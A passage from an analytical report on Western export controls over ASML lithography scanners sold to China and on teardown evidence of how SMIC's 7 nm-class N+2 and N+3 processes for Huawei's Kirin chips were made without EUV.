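ASML had good reason to call the change technical, because it already needed American permission for some of these sales. US export rules normally apply to a foreign-made product bound for China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. In October 2023, the Bureau lowered that threshold to zero for certain scanners. This gave Washington authority over the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, but only when the buyer was an advanced factory such as SMIC's 7 nm site. The 2024 Dutch rule moved licensing of these machines from Washington to The Hague.

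The 1.50 nm limit became European law in November 2025, when it moved to the EU's common export list (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2025), while the band from 1.50 to 2.40 nm remains a Dutch measure. Under these rules, ASML would need a licence to export any further immersion model to China unless the model's overlay were worse than 2.40 nm.

Drawing the line at immersion leaves dry scanners unrestricted, and they still have some use for advanced chips. SemiAnalysis calculated in early 2023 that dry scanners could print the 64 nm pitch of a 14 nm-class chip through multiple patterning. This would be inefficient, but doubling the cost of lithography would raise the cost of each wafer by only about 19%. The calculation leaves out overlay, so a factory would probably do worse than calculated.

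Another weakness is that a scanner's performance can change after the sale. Tom's Hardware mentions reports of grey-market upgrades to older DUV machines in China. The Dutch government has tried to limit this. It extended its controls to measuring and inspection equipment from April 2025 (Government of the Netherlands, *Export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened*, 2025). By November 2025, the Dutch list included tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, software for optimising DUV masks, and any equipment that raises a controlled scanner's output by 1% or more.

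### The line by factory

The central US test depends on the factory rather than the machine. Since October 2022, a supplier has needed a licence to send any item under US jurisdiction to a Chinese factory if it knows the item will help make advanced chips there. For logic chips, "advanced" means a process label of 16/14 nm or below, or a non-planar transistor such as the FinFET. Separate thresholds apply to memory chips. The Bureau presumes it will refuse these licences, but it considers applications case by case for factories in China owned by American or allied companies.

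A 12 nm process is on the restricted side of this line because 12 is below 16 and because TSMC's 12 nm process, like the 16 nm process it is based on, uses FinFETs. US rules put a Chinese factory making 12 nm chips in the same class as one making 7 nm chips, so the popular comparison of "12 nm against 3 nm" is wrong to treat 12 nm as the level China is allowed to reach. A factory making 28 nm chips with flat transistors is outside the restriction.

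The transistor test makes the line harder to evade. If a company sold its 14 nm process as "20 nm", the rule would still cover it because it uses FinFETs.

No limit on scanners could reproduce this line between factories. TSMC's 20 nm and 16 nm processes have the same wiring layers, so a scanner that can print one can print the other, even though only the 16 nm process is "advanced". Factories also need immersion scanners for 28 nm chips, because the finest wires in TSMC's 28 nm process have a pitch of about 90 nm. A dry scanner can't print that in one exposure, but an immersion scanner easily can. A Chinese company can therefore have an ordinary commercial reason to buy an NXT:1980i, and ASML can sell it one with a Dutch licence. The same machine can also print 12 nm chips, and 7 nm chips with more patterning steps.

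The House committee calls such equipment "node-agnostic" and considers it a serious gap. A buyer could pass the equipment to another factory or use it to make more advanced chips than US officials realise. One commenter had warned the Bureau that Chinese foundries might resell whole production lines to military suppliers. The Bureau acknowledged the concern but replied that transfers within China also need a licence and that equipment makers usually have staff on site.

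On-site staff are a reasonable safeguard against moving a scanner, because it is huge and needs expert installation. They are less help when a factory keeps the scanner where it is and changes what it prints. SemiAnalysis pointed out that Western governments did not know which process each DUV machine in China was used for. SMIC alone had more than a hundred of these machines by early 2023. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could rearrange them to process well over 100,000 wafers a month in the 7 nm class. That estimate covered only the scanners, and SMIC would also have needed enough of every other kind of equipment.

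### The line by buyer

The Entity List names organisations that the Bureau considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them US goods, but the Bureau can decide how strictly to review applications for each organisation. It listed SMIC in December 2020 under a fairly lenient policy, presuming refusal only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below and judging other applications individually.

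Many of those applications succeeded. The House Select Committee on the CCP obtained licensing records from two equipment makers for roughly 2021 to 2024:

| | Applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates | Approved | Denied | Returned without action | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 196 | 110 | 22 | 32 | 32 |
| Second company | 66 | 39 | 5 | 13 | 9 |

The Bureau approved more than half in both cases. The records don't identify the equipment, but the committee thinks it was very likely not the most advanced kind. The figures show that the Bureau still licensed equipment for SMIC while it was on the list, but not that this equipment was made specifically for 7 nm production.

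The list also restricts American companies much more than foreign ones. In 2024, the three large US equipment makers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) sold a combined $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time. ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to such companies, and Tokyo Electron of Japan sold $1.23 billion. From 2022 to 2024, the American companies' sales to these buyers fell by 56%, while the two foreign companies' sales more than tripled. The committee's category is wider than the Entity List because it includes companies under investment restrictions or on a Pentagon list, and the committee does not allege that any of these sales were illegal.

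The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) applied it to a wider range of chipmaking tools that December. But the rule exempts 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, whose own controls match the American ones fairly closely for the most advanced machines. Neither country has a comparable ban on supplying all tools and services to the companies on the US lists.

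The Bureau also can't list new companies until it knows what they do. The committee describes three Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, as part of a network working with Huawei. All three were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the five equipment makers from 2022 to 2024, but the Bureau didn't add them to the Entity List until December 2024.

Lam's sales suggest how quickly such companies can replace listed ones. From 2023 to 2024, its sales to companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to the larger group of companies that were under restrictions by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee says that Lam "may have shifted" its sales. But new Chinese factories were also buying equipment from all suppliers in these years, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that such companies replaced the listed ones.

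Common ownership can have a similar effect. The memory maker CXMT is under US restrictions, but its sister company CXJD is not, and all five equipment makers supply CXJD. In September 2025, the Bureau extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed one. That November, during a trade truce with China, it suspended the change for a year. Even in force, the rule would not cover companies that cooperate without owning each other.

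The committee and CNAS conclude that controls on immersion scanners should apply to the whole of China, as a bill in Congress called the MATCH Act would require. The sales figures support their argument that controls based on lists of buyers leave gaps. The existing rules have still slowed the part of the industry they were meant to slow. The committee found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips has grown only a little since the restrictions began, unlike its capacity for older chips.

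### Ordering advanced chips abroad

A Chinese company can design a chip and pay TSMC to make it using processes that no factory in China can match. US rules cover these orders because TSMC relies on American technology.

The October 2022 rule restricts AI chips above certain performance limits, including those that a foreign foundry makes for a Chinese customer. It also requires a company headquartered in China to get a US licence before sending the design files for such a chip out of the country, if it created the design with certain American software. The Bureau advises the foundry receiving the files to check for this licence.

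This arrangement depended heavily on what customers told the foundry. A customer could understate a chip's performance or hide its end user, and dies that TSMC made for another company ended up in Huawei's AI accelerators.

In January 2025, the Bureau began requiring foundries to presume that any logic chip at the 16/14 nm label or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can set the presumption aside if a US-approved designer vouches for the chip, or if the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. In the second case, an approved packaging company must confirm the count, or the foundry can confirm it itself if it packages the chip outside China.

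The chip size at which the transistor limit is reached depends on the process. At the densities given earlier for TSMC's processes, 30 billion transistors take up about 310 to 330 mm² at 7 nm and about 140 mm² at 3 nm. A single 12 nm die could not reach the limit even if it filled the largest field a scanner can print (858 mm² at 34 million transistors per mm² is about 29 billion), but a package with several such dies could.

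Phone processors usually fit under the limit, so Chinese companies can still obtain 3 nm phone chips. In May 2025, the phone maker Xiaomi introduced the XRING O1, which has 19 billion transistors and is made on TSMC's second-generation 3 nm process. Huawei cannot do the same, because separate US rules from 2020 stop foundries that use American technology from supplying it without a licence. Huawei, and any Chinese company that wants a large AI accelerator, must realistically rely on a factory in China.

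### What ASML sold to China

China's purchases from ASML rose while governments were tightening the rules. Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026) reports that China's share of the company's revenue rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. The first Dutch order took effect on 1 September, a month before that quarter ended.

The House committee's figures show how much of this buying went into lithography machines, and which kind:

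| Year | China's share of ASML's immersion scanners (units) | China's share of all ASML's lithography machines (units) | China's share of ASML's sales (value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | 29% | – |
| 2023 | 45% | 44% | – |
| 2024 | 70% | 59% | 36% of all revenue; 41% of system sales |
| 2025 | – | – | 33% of system sales |
| 2026 | – | – | about 20% of all revenue (forecast) |

The shares by value are lower because China buys none of the expensive EUV scanners. Tom's Hardware reports the 41% and 33% as shares of units, but that conflicts with the committee's 59% for 2024, so they are probably shares of the value of systems sold.

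If ASML sold about as many immersion scanners in 2024 as the 131 it sold in 2025, China's 70% share was roughly 90 machines. ASML had not expected the restrictions to remove much of its Chinese business. TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) reported that the products ASML could no longer ship from 2024 made up only 10–15% of its 2023 sales in China. Chinese buyers then bought many of the older models.

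China's share of ASML's net sales has since fallen to roughly 16% in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). In October, ASML forecast about 20% for the full year, as Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. The share would have to be well above 20% in the second half to reach that average. Part of the decline from 2024 is due to AI demand, which has raised ASML's sales of EUV scanners to other countries. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners worldwide in 2026, the same as in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*.

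Chinese buyers paid the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment $38 billion in 2024, which was 39% of the makers' worldwide revenue and 66% more than in 2022. The House committee found that state-owned companies paid 69% of this, or about $26 billion. The share of worldwide revenue that came from state-owned Chinese companies had more than doubled since 2022 at each of the five makers.

The committee treats state ownership as evidence that the Communist Party directly commands these customers. That is a broad inference, because Chinese state owners range from the central government to city investment companies, and many of their factories make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. The ownership figures are stronger evidence of financial backing, which lets buyers keep ordering scanners when a private company would wait for better prices or more customers. This helps explain how China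 could stock up so quickly in 2023 and 2024.

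## Huawei's 2023 phone chip: 7 nm-class printing without EUV

In late August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone without giving details of its processor. Days later, *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, reported the findings of the Canadian firm TechInsights, which had taken the phone apart. The processor was the Kirin 9000S, a new Huawei design that SMIC had made in the 7 nm class without EUV.

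TechInsights identified the process as 7 nm-class by measuring the die, the piece of silicon that holds the processor. Its features were finer than in SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than in a 5 nm process, and the spacing of the gates, fins and lowest wires fitted 7 nm. The die measured 107 mm², 2% more than Huawei's earlier Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made on its 5 nm process until US rules ended that business in 2020. Huawei's flagship phones then used Qualcomm processors limited to 4G, so the new chip also brought back 5G.

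### From N+1 to N+2

SMIC had reached the 7 nm class before. In 2022, TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* identified a chip from SMIC's first such process, N+1, in a bitcoin-mining machine. The news caused an outcry, but Clarke's *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* pointed out that people in the industry had long known that customers were sending SMIC designs for the process.

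N+1 was a borderline 7 nm process. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, found that its gate pitch and the pitch of its second wiring layer matched those of TSMC's 10 nm process. SMIC recovered the lost density through layout, using cells only six wire spacings tall, compared with 8.25 in TSMC's 10 nm process, and a narrower strip of unused silicon between neighbouring cells. N+1 reached 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the first 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Jones took the wide gate pitch as a sign that SMIC was still struggling with transistor performance, but thought it could tighten the pitches by 2023.

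SMIC did part of this in N+2, the process behind the Kirin 9000S. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown of a later Huawei chip, compares SMIC's newer N+3 process with N+2. Its percentages imply that N+2 has a gate pitch of about 63 nm and a finest metal pitch of about 40 nm, compared with 57 and 40 nm for TSMC's 7 nm process. Scaling the paper's density figure for N+3 by the change in gate pitch and cell height gives about 93 million transistors per square millimetre for N+2, within the 91–97 million range of TSMC's 7 nm process.

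At that density, a die holds about 30% fewer transistors than one of the same size on TSMC's 5 nm process, so Huawei had to make cuts, including to its AI hardware. The Kirin 9000 had three AI cores, while Huawei's chips on N+2 have two, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to a need to save space.

The phone chip was also better evidence of a usable process than the mining chip. A mining chip needs few kinds of circuit because it repeats a simple calculation, whereas a phone processor combines general-purpose cores, graphics, a modem, image processing and a lot of memory that must all work on one die. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes N+2 as the most advanced Chinese process without EUV that supports such a complete system.

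*Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) gives dates that put SMIC's volume production in this class five years after TSMC's, four after Samsung's and two after Intel's. Intel had struggled with its equivalent process for years, and in September 2023 it was still the best that Intel sold. Analysts Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis and Doug O'Laughlin emphasized this in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*. The comparison somewhat overstates SMIC's achievement, because SMIC was following a route that others had already shown to work and employed former TSMC engineers.

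Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, judged the finished chip's speed and power consumption comparable to those of Qualcomm chips that were one to two years old.

### The machines SMIC used

SMIC made the chip largely with foreign equipment. Koc and Hawkins (2024) report in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* that SMIC used machines from ASML and from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. They cite unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, some of whom said SMIC had obtained the American machines before the US ban of October 2022. The ASML machines were immersion scanners. An earlier Bloomberg report, reposted by Air Freight News, said there was no suggestion that ASML had broken export rules by selling them.

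SMIC lacked EUV scanners but had most of the other Western equipment that a 7 nm factory needs, so the title of TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* is misleading.

TSMC's first 7 nm process didn't use EUV either, as Jones notes. According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC used the original NXT:1980i scanner to raise production on that process to more than 100,000 wafers a month, with very high yield (the share of dies that work). SMIC could still buy scanners of the same series in 2023.

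Some analysts blame weak enforcement for SMIC's success. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, links the chip to "surprisingly loose" American licensing after October 2022. Patel and colleagues allege that SMIC bought tools for 28 nm production and used them for 7 nm. But N+1 chips were on sale by the summer of 2022, so SMIC must have had a complete set of 7 nm-class machines before the October rule. Loose licensing afterwards could have helped it refine the process and add capacity, but can't explain how SMIC first reached the 7 nm class.

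### Splitting a layer between two exposures

An immersion scanner can print lines no closer than 76 nm apart in one exposure, and N+2 needs wires about 40 nm apart. The most direct solution is to divide the pattern between two masks, a method engineers call litho-etch-litho-etch:

1. The factory covers the wafer with a tough film, the hard mask, and coats it with photoresist.
2. The scanner prints every second line of the pattern, at a pitch of 76 nm. An etching machine cuts these lines into the hard mask, and the factory strips off the photoresist.
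3. The factory applies fresh photoresist. The scanner prints the missing lines halfway between the first ones, and a second etch cuts them into the same hard mask.
4. A final etch transfers the combined pattern, now at a pitch of 38 nm, into the material underneath.

A third exposure and etch would bring the pitch down to about 25 nm, but aligning each exposure precisely with the others is difficult.

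Suppose a factory prints a layer of wires in two exposures, A and B, and aligns each to the layer below. It then prints the connections that will sit on top of the wires and aligns them to the A wires. Whether a connection hits a B wire depends on three alignments: the connections to A, A to the layer below, and B to that same layer. If each can be off by 2.5 nm, the NXT:1980Di's overlay between different machines, the worst case is 7.5 nm. But independent errors partly cancel, so engineers add their squares and take the root:

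√(2.5² + 2.5² + 2.5²) = 2.5 × √3 ≈ 4.3 nm

For 20 nm wires at a 40 nm pitch, a single error of 2.5 nm is an eighth of the wire's width, and 4.3 nm is more than a fifth. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Scanner | One alignment (nm) | Two alignments (nm) | Three alignments (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980Di, one machine for all exposures | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| NXT:1980Di, different machines | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
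| Chinese scanner in the 2024 catalogue | 8 | 11.3 | 13.9 |

A factory with the NXT:1980Di can stay within the industry roadmap's limit of 3.6 nm by keeping a wafer on the same machine for its critical exposures, though this makes scheduling less flexible. With the Chinese scanner, the combined error would be more than two-thirds of the width of a wire.

Errors between A and B also distort the layer itself. If the B lines shift by 3.5 nm, the gaps between neighbouring lines are alternately 16.5 and 23.5 nm wide. *Overlay error statistics for multiple-exposure patterning* (2019) describes the consequences. If the exposures define the wires, the insulation between them becomes thin in places and can break down. If they define the insulation, the wires come out in two different widths, which upsets signal timing.

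The same paper also shows that the square-root rule often overestimates the error, because the errors aren't fully independent. If the layer below is distorted, A and B both follow the distortion and stay aligned with each other. Two exposures on the same scanner also share its flaws. A factory can also align the connections to A and B jointly, so that neither set of wires takes the whole error. The 4.3 nm figure is therefore a cautious estimate for a factory that does none of this.

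### Letting thin films set the spacing

Self-aligned double patterning avoids the second exposure for the lines. The factory grows the extra lines on the sides of the printed ones:

1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 76 nm. The factory etches them into a temporary material and narrows them to about 19 nm.
2. A deposition machine coats everything with an even film about 19 nm thick, including the sides of the lines.
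3. An etch that cuts straight down removes the film from all flat surfaces. The film on the sides is much taller than it is thick, so it remains standing.
4. The factory dissolves the temporary lines. Two thin walls, called spacers, are left for every line the scanner printed, so the pitch is now 38 nm.
5. Another etch transfers the pattern of the spacers into the material underneath.

For quadruple patterning, the factory uses thinner films and treats the first spacers as new temporary lines. It coats their sides and then removes them, leaving twice as many spacers. The pitch falls from 76 nm to 38 nm with the first set of spacers and to 19 nm with the second. The whole sequence takes one lithography step and two film depositions, according to Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning*.

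The film's thickness now determines the distance between lines, and deposition machines control thickness very well. The remaining error comes from the width of the temporary lines. If they are slightly too wide or too narrow, the gaps between the spacers are uneven, a fault called pitch walk. Semiconductor Digest reports that research on quadruple patterning for pitches of 18 to 24 nm aimed for lines 7 nm wide that varied by only 0.5 nm.

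These methods produce only long parallel lines. Because the film wraps around the end of each temporary line, the spacers on its two sides are joined in a loop. The factory has to cut off the ends and divide the lines into the separate wires the circuit needs. Each cut requires an exposure with its own mask, so alignment matters again.

The effect of an overlay error depends on the pitch. A well-proportioned cut is as wide as the pitch, so it covers one wire and half the gap on either side. It can be misplaced by up to a quarter of the pitch before it leaves a sliver of its own wire or touches the next one. That margin is 10 nm at a 40 nm pitch but less than 5 nm at a 19 nm pitch, where an overlay error of 4.3 nm takes up nearly all of it. Cuts that are too close together for one exposure also need separate masks.

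N+2's wires are coarse enough for double patterning. The earlier example reached 40 nm by printing a 160 nm pattern and quadrupling it, but an immersion scanner can also get there by printing an 80 nm pattern and doubling it once. Ahmad and Wagner find that wires about 40 nm apart in a comparable TSMC process are consistent with double patterning, and N+2's wires are no finer. Below 38 nm, a single doubling is not enough. SMIC could therefore reach the 7 nm class using the simpler double patterning for its wiring, but shrinking the finest layers further pushes it towards quadruple patterning.

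### What the extra steps cost

A 7 nm chip takes up to 34 patterning steps on immersion scanners, compared with nine on EUV scanners, according to Tom's Hardware. James estimates that to print a single layer of wires 30 nm apart, an immersion scanner would need either quadruple patterning or three separate exposures, plus a couple of cut masks. That is three to five exposures in total, compared with one for EUV.

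TSMC has published a chart of the relative number of masks in each of its processes. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm*, AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* and SemiWiki have each turned the chart into approximate totals:

| TSMC process | WikiChip Fuse | AnandTech | SemiWiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 60 | 60 | – |
| 10 nm | 78 | 80–85 | – |
| 7 nm, without EUV | 87 | 90–95 | 78 |
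| 5 nm, with EUV | 81 | 75–80 | 70 |
| 5 nm, without EUV (hypothetical) | 115 | over 110 | – |

The totals differ, but in all three sets of figures EUV let TSMC make a denser chip with fewer masks. By WikiChip Fuse's figures, a 5 nm process would need 34 more masks without EUV.

Every additional exposure adds another round of coating, printing, developing, etching, cleaning and measuring, so each wafer spends longer in the factory. Immersion scanners are faster than EUV scanners, but not by enough to make up for this on the densest layers, where AnandTech assumes that one EUV exposure replaces four or five immersion exposures. TSMC later brought EUV into this class of chips with its 6 nm process, which replaces some immersion layers with EUV "for better yield and shorter cycle time", according to its annual report for 2020.

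More steps also bring more chances to ruin a die. If, for example, each patterning step spoiled 0.5% of the dies, 96% would still be good after nine steps and 84% after 34.

The financial penalty may be smaller than these counts suggest. Patel and colleagues estimate that making 5 nm chips without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55–60%. Lithography is about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer at that level, so the whole wafer would cost 17–18% more, which they round to 20%. This estimate leaves out any loss of yield, which can easily matter more. If the share of good dies fell from 80% to 60%, each working chip would cost a third more even at the same wafer cost, and about 56% more with the more expensive wafer. Jones is less optimistic. He considers 5 nm without EUV possible in theory but expects an expensive process with tight restrictions on how designers can lay out their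 chips.

### The argument over yield and volume

The phone embarrassed the US government because it had tried to stop China at 14 nm, and two companies on its Entity List had produced a 7 nm-class chip. The Commerce Department opened an investigation, and Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, promised the "strongest possible" action, according to Koc and Hawkins. Republican members of Congress wanted to cut Huawei and SMIC off from American technology completely.

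US officials also played down the chip's importance. Raimondo said there was no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale", according to the South China Morning Post's *For Chinese chip-making, lack of advanced lithography systems becomes a focal point*. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* cast doubt on whether such chips could be widely profitable and suggested that they might go into only a small fraction of Huawei's phones. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told Bloomberg he expected low yields to keep SMIC from reaching commercial volumes if it tried to advance without EUV.

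ASML's chief executive knew the machines well, but his company had an interest in persuading governments that the scanners it could still sell to China were no threat. His argument is also weaker for N+2 than for finer processes, because TSMC had already made 7 nm chips in large numbers without EUV.

Some commentators put the yield of the Kirin 9000S at only 10%, a figure Patel and colleagues called nonsense. They had heard from sources in China that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice as many as TSMC's 5 and 6 nm processes. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is e^(−average defects per die), which for a 1.07 cm² die is e^(−0.15), or about 86%. A 10% yield would require about 2.2 defects per square centimetre, fifteen times the rumoured number.

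Their other evidence was indirect. TechInsights' images showed straight, even fins and wires, whereas a process with problems tends to produce wavy ones. Phones with the chip also seemed to perform alike in tests that users posted online. When many chips barely work, manufacturers often accept weaker ones, so performance varies noticeably from phone to phone. Patel and colleagues admitted that none of this was conclusive. The evidence makes a yield as low as 10% look unlikely, but a few images and user tests can't distinguish a yield of 50% from one of 86%.

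The number of phones on sale couldn't establish the yield either, because the die is so small that roughly 600 fit on a wafer. At a yield of 10%, 10,000 wafers a month would supply enough chips for 600,000 phones, though each chip would cost nearly nine times as much to make as at 86%. Huawei might have paid that much for a time because it had no other source of advanced 5G processors.

Patel and colleagues calculated how many wafers SMIC's first 7 nm factory could produce if scanners were the only limit. They had heard that the factory would have 15 immersion scanners by mid-2024. They assumed 165 wafers per hour for each scanner, well below ASML's rating, and 60 exposures per wafer. Running continuously, the scanners could then complete about 30,000 wafers a month. With the 87 masks that WikiChip Fuse estimates for TSMC's 7 nm process, the total would be about 20,000.

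SMIC later made two more generations of Huawei's phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, on N+2. The process was therefore good enough to supply Huawei's phones year after year, contrary to what many expected in 2023. AI accelerators are harder to make because their dies are several times larger, so a single defect wastes much more silicon.

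## Huawei's Kirin 9030: how far SMIC's process has come

SMIC's next process, N+3, reached customers in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 phones. SMIC had published nothing about it, and observers guessed that it might be a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. Some people had also expected a 5 nm-class processor in the folding laptop that Huawei launched in May 2025, but TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) showed that SMIC had made that chip on N+2.

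TechInsights took the Kirin 9030 apart in December. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identifies N+3 as a further development of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology, denser than N+2 but well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Reuters' *Huawei Smartphone Uses Chinese Kirin 9030 Chip* (2025) quotes the firm as calling N+3 "substantially less scaled" than those processes. But a week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching the 5 nm class. Both descriptions are partly true, because N+3's logic density is about halfway between those of TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm processes.

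TechInsights sells its detailed measurements to subscribers. The fullest public measurements are in Ahmad and Wagner's June 2026 teardown, the first report from a laboratory SemiAnalysis built in Oregon. SemiAnalysis used the report to advertise the laboratory and to criticise TechInsights, its competitor, for investing too little. It had no commercial reason to agree with TechInsights, but it also found an improved 7 nm-class process.

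### Measuring a process from a finished chip

Ahmad and Wagner first marked the processor cores, graphics units and memory on a photograph of the whole die and compared their areas with those in the previous chip. To measure the process, they cut thin slices through the die and examined them with a transmission electron microscope, which sends a beam of electrons through the slice. Many of the images cover a strip 320 to 560 nm wide, enough for a few transistors and the wires above them.

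They cut the chip in two perpendicular directions, because a slice shows a wire's width and spacing only if the wire runs across the cut. Engineers number the wiring layers upwards from M0, which sits just above the transistors, and the wires in each layer run at right angles to those in the next. One cut therefore gave the dimensions of the fins and even-numbered layers, and the other gave those of the gates and odd-numbered layers.

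One image showed a puzzling pattern of three fins followed by five. The laboratory identified the chemical elements in the slice and found that the cut had missed the graphics circuits and landed in a block of memory beside them. The memory image was useful because logic and memory on the same die should share one grid of fins. A pattern printed at a pitch of 128 nm, with its lines then quadrupled to give a pitch of 32 nm, explains the spacing in both.

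Ahmad and Wagner also cut up a MediaTek Helio G99, a small chip for cheap phones, which TSMC makes on its 6 nm process, N6. They measured one of N6's wiring pitches at 43 nm but believe the true value is 40 nm. They measured its fin pitch at 34 nm, 1 nm more than the usual published figure. Differences of a nanometre or two between the processes therefore mean little.

### N+3 beside TSMC's N6

The N+2 values below are derived from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner report. Cell height is the height of the rows where designers place cells.

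| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| M0 wire pitch (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| M1 wire pitch (nm) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| M2 wire pitch (nm) | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

N+3 is 5% denser than N6, although TSMC uses EUV for some layers of N6. The two processes have the same gate pitch, so the whole difference comes from N+3's cells being 5% shorter.

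SMIC achieved this partly through layout. Early FinFET processes used three or four fins per transistor, but N+3 uses two, which saves space but reduces the current the transistor can deliver. SMIC also places the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, whereas N6 puts it off to the side. Finally, SMIC leaves one gate pitch of unused silicon between neighbouring cells in a row, instead of two. N6's densest cells also use two fins per transistor and leave a gap of one gate pitch.

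The rest of the gain comes from finer wires. N+3's M1 layer, at 38 nm, is at the limit of double patterning. M0 is finer, and its wires have slightly uneven widths of 21.5 to 24 nm, consistent with self-aligned quadruple patterning. TSMC's N6 needs only double patterning for its finest wires, so SMIC is using a harder method to reach about the same density.

The M0 trenches, the grooves that hold the copper wires, narrow towards the bottom much more than those of M1 and M2. Some narrowing is deliberate because it helps the copper fill the trench without gaps, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute its extent to the tight pitch. SMIC's fins look better than TSMC's. They are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on TSMC's N6, which should give the gate better control over the current, though tall fins at such a tight pitch are also harder to manufacture.

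N+3 seems to offer designers fewer types of cell than N6. The teardown found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030, while N6 also has faster, larger three-fin cells for circuits that limit a chip's speed. Ahmad and Wagner suspect that SMIC offers fewer types because it has fewer customers and because China's chip-design software is less developed.

None of these measurements gives N+3's yield or its cost per wafer, and sales to Huawei, which has no other supplier, don't settle either.

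### Why finer wires than Intel's don't make a better process

SemiAnalysis headlined its report with a comparison to Intel's 18A, the process used to make the company's Panther Lake laptop processors. N+3's smallest metal pitch is 32.5 nm, about 10% tighter than the 36 nm in those processors. Ahmad and Wagner themselves call the comparison cherry-picked. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* mistakenly reports the 10% as a lead in transistor density. N+3 is 38% less dense than 18A's densest cells, which implies that those cells have about 184 million transistors per square millimetre.

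M0 mostly connects transistors inside a single cell. Transistor density also depends on gate pitch, cell height and the layers above M0, which carry signals between cells. SMIC needs very fine M0 wires because they share their layer with the power lines, which are 55 nm wide and run along the top and bottom of every cell. Intel moved the power lines to the back of the wafer, so it doesn't have to pack the signal wires on the front as tightly. Intel's 18A also supports a 32 nm pitch, but Panther Lake mostly uses faster, larger cells that don't need it.

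The transistors also differ, because the gate in 18A surrounds the channel on all sides, while the gate of a FinFET covers only three. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* cites this and the power lines on the back as reasons 18A is considerably more efficient.

### What Huawei gained from N+3

The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², almost the same as its predecessor, the Kirin 9020. Huawei used the extra density to add a processor core, a third AI core, two graphics units and larger caches. Graphics performance rose by 70–79% in two tests. Ahmad and Wagner rate the chip overall as similar to the best Android phone chips of three years earlier.

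The Kirin 9030 falls further behind in energy efficiency. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts. Apple's small low-power core draws 1 watt and is 20% faster on integer arithmetic, so it does 5.4 times as much work per unit of energy. Most of that gap can't come from the manufacturing process, since TSMC's figures imply that going from 7 nm to 3 nm roughly halves power consumption. Core design also matters, and a core running near its top speed is always less efficient than a slower one.

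A fairer comparison is with the fast core of Apple's M1, a 2020 chip that TSMC made on its 5 nm process. Both cores draw about 4.5 watts, but Apple's is 57% faster. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, mainly because of its design, and runs at a clock speed about 16% higher (1.57 ÷ 1.35), which depends more on the process. The design also depends partly on the process, because a denser process gives designers more transistors to build a more capable core.

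The Kirin 9030's medium-sized cores got faster but became 7% less efficient at integer work, because their power consumption rose more than their performance. Neither these nor the smallest cores could hold their rated top speed in tests. Heat, power supply or unstable circuits could each explain this.

### What further shrinking would take

Ahmad and Wagner project two more generations without EUV and call them N+4 and N+5. They give no dates, and SMIC has not announced either generation.

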